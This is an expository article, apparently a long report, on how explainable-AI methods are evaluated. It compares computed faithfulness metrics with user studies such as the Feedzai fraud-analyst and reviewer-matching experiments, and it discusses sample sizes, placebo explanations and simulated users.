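Whether a method passes the test also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed. Researchers still use the test, with adjustments. For example, *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports two similarity measures and omits a third, citing Binder and colleagues' criticism of it.

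### What the researcher is spared

Petsiuk and colleagues' experiments show that these tests can require little new work. They used photographs from three public collections and, for ImageNet, networks that others had already trained. They took rivals' results from published papers where they could and ran the rivals' public code where they could not. The deletion test gives each method a single score, which makes the methods easy to compare in a table. For one network, the scores were 0.108 for their own method, RISE, 0.122 for LIME, 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for sliding a grey square across the image. They write that such a metric is free of human bias and "saves time and resources".

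A correctness check involves no participants, so researchers don't have to recruit, pay or train anyone, or consult an ethics board. Baer and colleagues needed their university's approval for an experiment in which 200 people looked at graphs. If a reviewer asks for another dataset, or the researchers find a bug, they can often rerun the whole comparison overnight. An ImageNet picture at the usual size has 50,176 pixels, and removing 224 at a time means running the network 224 times. RISE runs the same network on 8,000 masked copies of a picture to produce a single heatmap, so checking the heatmap takes a small fraction of the computing needed to make it.

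Ready-made software makes correctness checks even easier. One review that Dembinsky and colleagues cite found 86 metrics in 17 toolkits. Nauta and colleagues add that researchers can use a computed score to compare methods formally, and that developers can train a model to improve the score directly, which they could hardly do with a panel of doctors. They also report complaints that user studies pay online participants poorly and that other researchers can rarely replicate them.

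Retraining tests are the exception because they need a lot of computing. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 modified datasets and needed well over a thousand training runs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compares eight methods at five levels of removal with three repeats, which is 120 training runs, and had to use small images because ImageNet would have taken too long. Tomsett and colleagues left ROAR out of their study partly because it needs so much computing. But even these tests use machine time, which a well-funded laboratory can buy without changing how it works.

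### No answer key

A classifier's output is easy to check when someone already knows the right answer, for example that a photograph shows a goldfish. Explanations rarely come with a known right answer. As Hooker and colleagues put it, if researchers knew what was important to the model, they would not need to estimate it. For the same reason, they can't easily check whether a metric scores explanations correctly.

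Tomsett and colleagues instead tested whether the metrics' scores were consistent, using psychologists' methods for assessing personality and ability tests. An inconsistent metric can't be trusted, though consistency doesn't guarantee that a metric measures the right thing. They checked whether a metric ranks explanation methods in the same order from one image to the next, and whether different metrics agree about the same heatmaps. They found that the metrics could be unreliable on individual images and did not all measure the same property.

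In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) use a small example to show how sensible metrics can conflict. Their model has four features and an output of 20, and removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They score three explanations on three metrics. Infidelity is how far the attributions are from those single-feature drops. Sufficiency is how much output is lost when only the two top-ranked features are kept, and comprehensiveness is how much is lost when those two are removed.

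| Attributions to features 1–4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on one of the three measures. The first exactly matches the drop in output when any single feature is removed, but it scores worst on the other two measures because the features interact. Features 1 and 2 on their own produce an output of only 1, while features 3 and 4 together produce 6.

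Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of the three metrics is mistaken. Calling a list of important features "faithful" could mean that the prediction depends on those features or that they are enough to produce it. They think the explanation's use should determine the choice of metric as far as it can. They test this on the notice in which a US lender must give a refused applicant the principal reasons, and find that its purpose and legal rules justify some choices of metric but leave others open. The argument is persuasive, but it means that one convenient score may not suit every use. A fraud analyst deciding which warning sign to clear up needs to know which features the fraud score depends on, so a good result on a sufficiency metric would be the wrong evidence.

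Metrics disagree on real systems too, though not always. *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that read documents, found correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 between one faithfulness metric and several others, while two metrics showed no correlation with the rest. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two tests of whether language models' written explanations were faithful gave opposite verdicts on 48% of cases in one dataset, averaged over four models, which is about as often as two coin tosses would disagree. Different families of tests can also conflict. Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation, which does badly on tests that scramble the model, clearly beats several gradient methods on tests that cover up parts of the image.

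### How a new method comes out on top

There are so many defensible tests that the inventor of a new method has a good chance of finding one where it outscores its rivals. Suppose the method is exactly as good as four rivals, and the inventor scores all five on ten unrelated metrics. The chance that the new method comes first on at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Real metrics overlap, so the true chance is lower, but a reader who sees only the winning metric cannot tell how many others the inventor tried.

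This can happen in good faith. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) introduces a method that scores best on deletion, while RISE scores best on insertion. The paper attributes this difference to insertion rewarding spread-out heatmaps and deletion rewarding sharp ones. It then argues that deletion is the better test because it starts from the real image and stays closer to it. The argument is reasonable, but it also favours the paper's own method.

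A method's ranking also depends on which methods it is compared with. In the paper that introduced it, RISE beat three other methods on both deletion and insertion. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) compared it with more methods. RISE still had the best insertion score on ImageNet, at 0.50, but its deletion score of 0.044 was well behind the 0.014 of two methods missing from the original table.

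After choosing a metric, a researcher must still choose its settings. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, compared three attribution methods on a deletion-style score, using only settings common in the literature. They tried 18 combinations of three patch sizes, three ways of painting over pixels, and rescaling the attributions or not. On handwritten digits, a plain gradient method won when pixels were replaced with random noise, and a method called LRP won when they were blurred. On chest X-rays, the researchers could make any of the three methods win. On photographs of clothing and on ImageNet, the settings their search picked did not change the winner. Because they were looking for such reversals, the study shows that researchers can change the winner through their choice of settings, but it does not measure how often they do.

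Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest ranking the methods under every reasonable combination of settings and reporting the average rank. The gradient method ranked first on three of the four datasets under their standard settings, but last when averaged over all settings and datasets. The ranks varied widely, so LRP's narrow lead over the third method, a version of SHAP, means little. Averaging also multiplies the computing required, and someone still has to decide which settings are reasonable.

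## How an effectiveness check works and what it costs

An effectiveness check is an experiment in which some people do a task with an explanation, others do the same task without one, and researchers compare the results. Several choices the researchers make can cause a useless explanation to look helpful. Most ways of preventing this require more participants, or participants who are harder to find.

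### Building the comparison

The researchers start by naming a user and a decision. For the fraud panel, these are the analyst and the choice to approve, reject or refer a payment. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, criticize some studies for skipping this step and asking participants which explanation is "better" without saying what it is for. The answer depends on the purpose, because an engineer debugging a model may insist on a faithful explanation, while a lay person taking advice from an AI system may accept a less faithful one if it is shorter.

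Researchers next choose what to compare the explanation with. If an analyst does better with a fraud score and an explanation than with the payment details alone, either the score or the explanation could be responsible. To isolate the explanation's effect, researchers need a group that sees the details and the score without it. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a 2018 experiment for lacking such a group. Five anaesthetists used records of past operations to judge which patients were at risk of low blood oxygen, and they did better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than on their own. Since nobody was tested with the predictions alone, the experiment can't show whether the explanations contributed anything. The choice of comparison can change the result. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, cites an earlier review in which people with explained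 AI advice outperformed people with no AI, but did no better than people who got the advice without explanations.

People may also work differently just because an explanation is on the screen. They may slow down, or try harder because they expect the system to help. *Evaluating Interactive AI* (2024) compares this to the placebo effect in medicine. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) believe almost any explanation will look better than none on most measures, so a comparison with no explanation is weak evidence of quality. A placebo explanation, such as a list of features picked at random, helps to solve this problem because it looks real but contains nothing useful. If analysts do equally well with the placebo, the content of the real explanation isn't what helps them.

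The participants should be people who do the job, or people much like them. Researchers randomly assign them to conditions, since otherwise one group might get the better analysts or the easier payments. Alternatively, everyone can work under every condition, with the payments assigned at random. This takes fewer people because each person's results are compared across conditions, but practice and tiredness can distort the results unless the order of conditions varies. In *CoAX* (2026), a study of how people reason with explanations, each participant saw only two of the three versions, in separate sessions of ten trials, partly to limit fatigue.

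An effectiveness check should mainly measure how well people do the task. Researchers can also ask for people's opinions, but not as a substitute. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* reports that explanations tended to make people feel they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on their measured understanding. Of the 97 papers it covers, 31 measured trust and about 20 measured how well people performed together with the AI.

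Researchers should choose the main comparisons before they see the data, and ideally register them publicly. If they test four useless explanations against a baseline at the usual 5% threshold, and the tests are independent, there is a 19% chance that at least one will appear to make a difference (1 − 0.95⁴). They therefore need a stricter threshold for each test, which requires more data.

### How many people it takes

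Suppose analysts make the right decision 70% of the time with the fraud score alone, and researchers want to know whether an explanation raises this to 75%. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. They also want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. A standard formula gives the number of decisions needed in each condition:

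n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.70 and p₂ is 0.75. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% power. The formula gives about 1,250 decisions per condition.

This assumes that the decisions are independent, as if 1,250 people had made one each. But each person makes several, and one person's decisions tend to resemble each other because some people are better at the task than others. If each person makes 20 decisions and the correlation between them is 0.05, the researchers have to multiply the total by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95. They then need about 2,430 decisions, or 122 people, per condition. A study with a baseline, a placebo and one real explanation would need 366 people.

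| Improvement to detect | Independent decisions per condition | Decisions per condition, at 20 per person | People per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to 72% | 8,080 | 15,750 | 788 |
| 70% to 75% | 1,250 | 2,430 | 122 |
| 70% to 80% | 290 | 570 | 29 |

Halving the size of the improvement roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. Asking each person for more decisions helps only up to a point. With a correlation of 0.05, one person's decisions never provide more information than 20 independent ones. Detecting the rise to 75% would therefore take at least 63 people per condition, however many decisions each person made.

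Researchers can find 366 members of the public online in a few days, but it is harder to find that many fraud analysts, or radiologists who specialise in one kind of scan. The organisation that worked with Amarasinghe and colleagues had three suitable analysts, and all three took part.

With so few experts, the practical solution is to have each work under every condition. If an explanation helps them all about equally, the differences between them largely cancel out, and the study again needs only about 1,250 decisions per condition. But the result then describes those three people, and other analysts might respond differently.

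### Three analysts and 3,500 payments

Amarasinghe and colleagues ran their experiment with the fraud-detection company Feedzai, using real past payments to the online merchant. About 15% of these were fraudulent, the usual rate among payments the merchant sends for review. The three analysts worked under seven conditions, with 500 payments in each, so each analyst made more than 1,100 decisions on average.

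In one condition the analysts saw only the payment details, and in another they also saw the model's fraud score. Three more conditions added an explanation that listed the six most important features, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it. One used a version of SHAP. Another used LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case. The third used TreeInterpreter, which tracks how the score changes along the branches of the model's decision trees. The last two conditions used placebo explanations, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of the payment.

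The researchers measured performance by estimating how much revenue the merchant lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. They assumed that an approved legitimate payment is worth four times its amount to the merchant, counting future purchases. They put the cost of a missed fraud at three times the payment, because the merchant loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. Wrongly blocking a customer was assumed to cost 0.8 times the payment, based on a 50% chance of losing that sale and a 10% chance of losing later sales worth three times the payment.

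Simple accuracy can therefore be misleading. If 15 of 100 payments of $100 each are fraudulent, perfect decisions would earn $34,000. An analyst who misses 8 frauds and blocks 10 good customers is right 82% of the time and loses $3,200. Another who misses 10 frauds and blocks 6 good customers is right 84% of the time but loses $3,480.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Seconds per payment |
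|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 |
| Details and fraud score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 |

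The fraud score made the analysts faster and more accurate, though it did not significantly reduce the revenue lost. Much of the time saved came from fewer referrals to senior colleagues, which the researchers counted as ten extra minutes each. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve revenue, accuracy or the referral rate. SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds per payment. With LIME, analysts had the highest accuracy in the table and also the largest loss of revenue, but neither difference from the score alone was statistically significant.

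The analysts still felt better informed with the explanations. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 36% when they also had LIME, and 33% when they also had TreeInterpreter. They rated the placebos poorly, so they could tell a sensible list from a senseless one, but their decisions were about as good with either.

The experiment has several weaknesses. With 500 payments per condition, it had an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy of about six percentage points, but would probably have missed a rise of two. The conditions also came in a fixed order, with the payment details first, then the score, then the explanations, starting with SHAP and ending with the placebos. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts got better at ignoring explanations over time. Some of the delay with SHAP may therefore have occurred because it was new, and a fair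 comparison with the placebos would need a varied order. The researchers chose the cost figures after the experiment, which could have introduced bias, but the accuracy results do not depend on those figures and also show no benefit.

The analysts also reviewed only payments with uncertain model scores, and explanations of such scores may be less useful than most. Unlike at work, they got no feedback on their decisions, so they had little chance to learn when an explanation was worth reading. In interviews, one analyst said that if an explanation didn't make sense, they stopped using it and worked much faster. Another read each explanation and checked it against the payment details. The analysts suggested showing how accurate the explanations had been on earlier payments, and putting the important details in one window to avoid scrolling.

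The study is valuable partly because Jesus and colleagues had already run a similar one with the same merchant and analysts, and reached a more favourable conclusion. In the earlier experiment, the fraud score made the analysts faster but much less accurate, and explanations recovered much of the lost accuracy. But half the payments were fraudulent, the analysts could not refer a payment to a colleague, and the researchers measured accuracy without considering what each mistake cost. The analysts were used to 15% fraud, so they may well have judged badly when the rate was 50%. Nobody has tested which of the changes between the studies led to the different conclusions, and with three analysts some of the difference could be chance. The later study is still a better guide to what would happen at work, because its conditions were closer to those of the job.

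### Matching papers to reviewers

In a second study, *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked at how large conferences choose reviewers for submitted papers. Software produces a shortlist for each paper, and an organiser chooses from it. The researchers wanted to know what extra information would help the organiser choose. Some of them had worked on the fraud study, which took analysts away from their regular jobs. According to Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, the team learned from that experience and started with a stand-in task for members of the public.

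Participants read a short news summary and had three minutes to pick which of three articles it came from. Each article was shown with a language model's score for how closely it matched the summary. Twelve of the 16 questions were hard, because all three articles covered the same topic and differed only in small details. On these, the highest-scoring article was the right one only a third of the time, no better than guessing.

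Kim and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and used a pilot study to set the sample size. They randomly assigned 275 people to five groups and kept the 271 who passed two attention checks. One group saw only the articles and scores. The other four also saw text highlighted by SHAP, by a program that picks out an article's key sentences, or by one of two aids the researchers designed for this task.

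On the hard questions, people with no highlights were right 46.6% of the time, compared with 35.2% for those with SHAP highlights and 36.7% for those with key sentences. With the better of the two purpose-built aids, accuracy rose to 58.6% and the average time per hard question fell from 41.7 to 32.9 seconds. All the differences in accuracy from the no-highlights group were statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. Groups of about 54 people were enough because the effects were large, around 10 percentage points or more.

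Most people in every group with highlights said the highlights had helped, including those whose accuracy had fallen. Chen and Talwalkar describe the participants as more confident, though the survey question was about helpfulness. A study that relied on this question would have reported success for all four kinds of highlight.

SHAP probably failed because it marked the words that raised or lowered the model's score, and on the hard questions the score did not help identify the right article. In one example about a volcano, only the right article mentioned rising rivers, and SHAP did not visibly highlight that passage. Without using the score, the successful aid marked the sentences in each article that were most similar to each sentence of the summary, then the phrases that matched exactly.

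That aid doesn't explain the model, so its success is not a success for XAI. It also had an advantage because the researchers designed both the aid and the task. They had edited the summaries by hand to include a detail found only in the right article, the kind of detail a search for matching text should find. The aid may do less well on real reviewer profiles, which are longer and may have no single right answer. The result for SHAP is harder to dismiss, though it too comes from members of the public matching news stories.

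### The quality of existing studies

Both experiments compared explanations with a baseline and measured whether people made the right decisions. But when Pičulin and colleagues analysed 607 XAI papers with user studies, they found that most of the studies fell short on basics such as being reproducible, discussing limitations, comparing with a baseline or using placebo explanations. The participants and tasks also tended to have little in common with real users and their work.

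Suh and colleagues found similar problems in the 128 papers that included some form of test on people. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and three gave only an approximate number. Many did not report the participants' expertise or whether the participants had any connection with the authors. Several relied on two or three experts, and many used college students in place of the pilots, doctors or security specialists the system was meant for. Some studies asked leading questions, such as a yes-or-no question about whether participants thought the system was explainable, or a choice between the new explanation and a rival with grammatical errors or obvious logical flaws.

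The number of user studies has grown quickly. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) reviewed 220 papers with user studies from 2012 to mid-2022, including 6 from 2018 and 84 from 2021. Most of the 220 gave no reason for their sample size, and most drew conclusions about people well beyond the group sampled. The review found no evidence that the quantitative studies with broader conclusions had larger samples.

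Medicine has the same problem, even though the intended users are usually easy to identify. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) examined 274 papers on health applications that had passed an earlier screening. They excluded 84 that had no user study, 39 that did not evaluate the explanation and 19 that left out important details of the study. They excluded another 18 because the participants lacked the relevant knowledge, such as people with no medical background who assessed a system for predicting breast cancer. After further exclusions, 82 papers remained.

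Studies that measure performance give mixed results. Müller reviewed 68 of them, from 52 publications, all on saliency maps, which are heatmaps for image classifiers. The maps sometimes helped, but they quite often made no difference or made performance worse. They helped more often when people judged the AI, for instance by predicting its output or spotting a bias, than when people used the AI to judge an image. When people judged an image, the maps usually helped only if the AI was right. This limits their value as a safeguard, because human checks matter most when the AI is wrong.

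Most papers in the field propose a new explanation method, yet Müller also found that the choice of method had surprisingly little effect on the results. The review set no minimum standard for study quality, though, so some null results may come from samples that were too small, and some benefits from poor controls. The results also depended heavily on what the researchers compared the maps with.

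### Simulated users

Because human participants are the main expense, some researchers have tried to replace them in the early stages. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes SimEvals ("simulated evaluations"), in which a machine-learning model takes the participant's place. SimEvals are meant to narrow a long list of candidate explanations to a few worth testing on people.

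For the fraud panel, the researchers would collect past payments and label each one fraudulent or legitimate. They would train one simulated user on the payment details and fraud score, and others on the same information plus one explanation each, such as SHAP. They would then test every simulated user on payments it had not seen. If the one with SHAP is clearly more accurate than the one with no explanation, SHAP contains information that could help with this decision, in a form a learner can use.

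Chen and colleagues compared simulated users with people on three tasks. In the first, the user predicts the model's output. In the second, the user says whether the output would go up if one feature increased. In the third, the user works out whether the model's training data contained an error that replaced some people's real ages with an average. The human results for the first task came from an earlier study. For each of the other two, the researchers recruited 80 people online, 20 for each version. Each person practised on 15 examples and was then tested on 15 more. The tasks also included explanations from Anchors, which gives a rule that is enough to fix the prediction, and from GAM, a simple model that adds up a separate effect for each feature.

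| Task | Explanation | Simulated user, with the most data | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Predict the effect of a change | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Detect the data error | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
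| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

When an explanation gave the simulated users a large advantage, it helped people too. For both groups, LIME came out well ahead on the second task and well behind SHAP and GAM on the third. No single method was best at everything, which supports the argument for testing explanations on a specific task. Small differences did not carry over from simulated users to people. On the second task, simulated users did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse, though neither difference was reliable. People also scored 12 to 36 points lower than the simulated users.

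Chen and colleagues say that SimEvals should inform user studies, not replace them. A simulated user shows whether the explanation contains the necessary information, but people also have to notice it, understand it and decide how far to trust it. A simulated user also doesn't get tired or have the biases that lead people to accept bad advice.

With enough training, a simulated user can learn to ignore an explanation that doesn't help, so adding the explanation should seldom lower the simulated user's accuracy by much. But in the fraud study the explanations took up the analysts' time, and in the matching study SHAP made people less accurate. SimEvals are therefore better at finding explanations that contain too little information than at finding ones that distract or mislead. They are a reasonable first filter, but passing one is weak evidence that an explanation will help anyone.

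*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) applies SimEvals to the Feedzai task. Simulated users showed no significant difference between the three explanation methods, which matches the results from the analysts. The paper presents this agreement as evidence for SimEvals but acknowledges limited statistical power. The evidence is weak, because a test with too little power to detect a difference would also have found none.

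Another approach is to simulate a user who reasons more like a person. In *CoAX*, researchers watched how people used explanations to predict an AI model's output, sorted their reasoning into strategies, and built a cognitive model of how people understand explanations. If such a cognitive model works, it could reproduce people's mistakes as well as their successes. But developing it took two user studies, so it will save money only if it also works for explanations and tasks that those participants never saw.

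## Whether correctness scores predict usefulness

The shortage of effectiveness checks matters because researchers probably can't infer how much an explanation will help people from the easier tests of correctness. The few studies of this link suggest that badly wrong explanations hurt people's performance. But differences in correctness scores between popular methods are a poor guide to which method will help more, and many people gain little from an entirely correct explanation.

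### An experiment that set correctness in advance

Baer and colleagues ran the most direct test. They wanted to vary only how correct an explanation was. Nobody knows the right explanation for a real model, so they made up both the data and the AI. Each item was a jagged, mostly random line of 200 points with an added peak or valley 30 points wide. The simulated AI put lines with an added peak in class A and lines with an added valley in class B. The random part had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one was hard to spot by eye.

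A heatmap highlighted the stretch of the line that had supposedly determined the AI's decision. In the fully correct version, the highlight covered the added peak or valley. For the other versions, the researchers slid the highlight sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right stretch. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike. Even a fully correct heatmap showed only where to look, so participants still had to work out that peaks meant A and valleys meant B.

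Each of the 200 participants saw heatmaps of only one level of correctness. They practised on 20 lines, predicting how the AI would classify each one and then seeing the answer. They were then tested on 20 more lines without feedback. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Correctness of heatmaps | People | Average share of correct predictions | People who could state the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
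| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Predictions were clearly worse at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, since the data fit anything from a loss of about 15 percentage points to a gain of about 2. Lowering correctness from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, and the researchers could rule out a further loss of 10 points or more.

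Baer and colleagues think this points to a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors stop mattering. A simpler explanation fits about as well. Understanding may have declined steadily until there was almost none left. The average at 70% was only 4.4 points above chance, so it could not fall much further, and the two steps before that lowered it by similar amounts, 6.6 and 8.1 points.

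The averages also combine people who did very differently. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test items right, while many others did no better than chance. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Errors in the heatmaps therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who caught on, rather than making everyone do slightly worse.

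It is unclear why so many people failed with fully correct heatmaps. Some may have misunderstood the format, since 23 participants across the four groups described only the highlighted areas, not the shape of the line, when asked for the AI's rule. Success is also hard to interpret, because only 12 of the 23 people who predicted well with fully correct heatmaps could state the rule. The others may have learned it without being able to put it into words, or found some other way to use the heatmaps.

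In this task, a low correctness score was more informative than a high one. At 70% or below, an explanation was almost sure to fail, but even at 100%, more than half the participants got fewer than 16 items right. Every group had a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether the 70% heatmaps had no effect or made participants do worse than they would have with no heatmap. It is also uncertain how far the results apply to real systems. Overlap with a planted region is a different measure from the deletion scores that many papers report, and nobody knows where existing methods would fall on this scale. Real explanations may also be wrong in more complicated ways than a sideways shift.

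### Scores of existing methods

Three other teams tested whether existing methods with better scores helped people more. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 1,150 people recruited online tried to learn how an image classifier behaved. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images along with the classifier's answers and heatmaps, then predicted its answers for seven new images. The new images had no heatmaps, so participants needed to have learned something general about the classifier. For comparison, some participants learned without heatmaps, and others saw irrelevant ones that marked eye-catching areas of the image.

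The results depended heavily on the task. One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. Averaged over the three rounds, people predicted its answers correctly 62% of the time without heatmaps and 82% with Grad-CAM. For leaves from two plant families, plain gradients were among the most helpful methods, although they were among the least helpful for the huskies. For two kinds of fox that the classifier often confused, none of the six methods helped. The irrelevant heatmaps gave no clear benefit on any task.

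Researchers commonly use deletion scores to choose between explanation methods, but the scores did not predict which methods would help. If anything, methods with better scores tended to be less useful. This trend comes from six methods and the two tasks where heatmaps helped at all, which is too little evidence to conclude that faithfulness makes a method less useful.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 members of the public to judge whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. They compared the heatmaps' pointing-game and overlap scores with people's accuracy on the same images. For Grad-CAM on everyday photographs, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22, so the scores accounted for at most 5% of the variation in accuracy. The correlations were close to zero for another heatmap method, and for both methods on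 photographs of dog breeds.

These scores mainly measure plausibility, so plausibility was a poor guide to usefulness here. A result more relevant to faithfulness comes from another group in the same study, who saw heatmaps from a program that marks the most noticeable object in a picture and has no access to the classifier. On everyday photographs, including many that the classifier had mislabelled, this group was right 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% for people who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps and 72.4% for those who saw no heatmap. People did best, at 76.1%, when they saw three similar training images from the class the classifier had predicted. On the dog breeds, none of these aids improved overall accuracy, and the similar training images significantly reduced it.

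In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation on seven metrics and in an experiment with 166 graduates in information or communication technology. Participants looked at heatmaps for three images of one kind of object, then estimated how often the classifier recognised that kind correctly. Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of the seven metrics, including deletion. But people made the best estimates with Grad-CAM, missing the true figure by 18 percentage points on average, compared with 20 for Guided Backpropagation and 21 for LIME. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three methods. In an earlier study, Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps barely changed when researchers scrambled the network, so its good scores here are also a reason to doubt the metrics.

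Kares and colleagues also checked whether, within each method, people made better estimates from heatmaps that scored better. Of the 21 combinations of method and metric, 12 showed a statistically significant link. In seven of those 12, better scores went with worse estimates. However, all the comparisons used the same 12 kinds of object, so anything else that made some kinds easier or harder to judge could have produced these links.

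### Explanations that are plainly wrong

Experiments with explanations that are clearly wrong have found more consistent effects. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) asked 136 people to identify birds, first alone and then with an AI's answer and an explanation. The explanation was either a sentence about the bird's appearance or three similar photographs. When people started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they were more likely to switch to its answer if the explanation was correct. This was especially true of the 53 participants who knew less about birds.

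Baer and colleagues report that, overall, incorrect explanations reduce accuracy, particularly for non-experts. They also describe an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which people identified architectural styles with an AI's help. Incorrect explanations made people perform worse both while they had the AI and afterwards, when they worked without it.

In the bird experiment, Morrison and colleagues called a set of three photographs "incorrect" if two of them showed a different species from the one the AI had named. But the photographs were still the closest matches according to the image features the researchers used, so an "incorrect" set might have been an accurate sign that the AI was confusing several species. That could be useful when the AI is wrong. The study's regression results suggest that mismatched photographs helped people stick to their own right answer in those cases,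 although the paper describes this finding inconsistently.

### Why the results seem to conflict

The findings conflict partly because the explanations' errors differed in size. The bird experiment compared explanations that fitted the AI's answer with ones that did not, while the studies of existing methods compared explanations that may have been about equally correct. Suppose one method is 5 points more correct than another on Baer and colleagues' scale, and that people's accuracy falls at a constant rate as correctness drops from 100% to 70%. The more correct method would then raise accuracy by about 2.4 points. People's scores varied so widely that a study would need roughly a thousand people per method to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Colin and colleagues had about 30 people per method on each task, and Kares and colleagues had about 55.

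Existing methods also differ in the appearance of their heatmaps, not only in correctness. Grad-CAM produces broad patches of colour, whereas Guided Backpropagation mostly picks out edges. A more faithful heatmap could be harder to read, which could hide any benefit from its faithfulness. Colin and colleagues found some sign of this with the huskies, where simpler heatmaps tended to help more. Baer and colleagues avoided the problem by giving all their heatmaps the same appearance.

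Imprecise measurements weaken correlations further. A standard formula gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the human result)

Reliability runs from 0, for pure noise, to 1. With made-up reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.23, about the highest that Nguyen and colleagues found. Noise on this scale is plausible because their design guaranteed only two viewers for each pair of image and explanation. Tomsett and colleagues had also found that faithfulness metrics can be unreliable on individual images.

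Because faithfulness scores are noisy, their weak correlations with usefulness are poor evidence that faithfulness itself is unimportant. The weak correlations are better evidence against using current scores to pick the most useful method, since that choice would be subject to the same noise.

The studies also gave people different amounts of information besides the explanation. Nguyen and colleagues' participants could see the photograph, and often judged the label correctly even when the heatmap missed the object. Baer and colleagues designed their task so that people had only the explanation to rely on. Correctness probably matters more then. This fits Müller's finding that heatmaps help less often when people judge the image than when they judge the AI.

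### The case for testing correctness first

*What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (Sokol and Vogt, 2024) argues that researchers should test the algorithm behind an explanation separately from its presentation, and mostly by computation. Sokol and Vogt worry, among other things, that an explanation can persuade people without being true of the model. Nauta and colleagues add that people prefer simple explanations that match their expectations. A user study can therefore give a false explanation a high score, and developers who refine a method to please users may make its explanations more convincing but less accurate.

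Baer and colleagues' results suggest that asking users whether an explanation is good will not reliably reveal that it is wrong. In the group with 55% correct heatmaps, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were barely better than chance. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed. Participants' ratings of the explanations were somewhat related to how well they predicted the AI when the heatmaps were fully correct, but almost unrelated at the other levels of correctness.

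Sokol and Vogt call an explanation dangerous if it is effective but incorrect, and a wasted effort if it is correct but ineffective. The first kind is worse in many settings because it is harder to detect. A rejected loan applicant can see when the reason given is useless, but if the reason is convincing and false, they may spend a year paying off a debt that had no effect on the decision.

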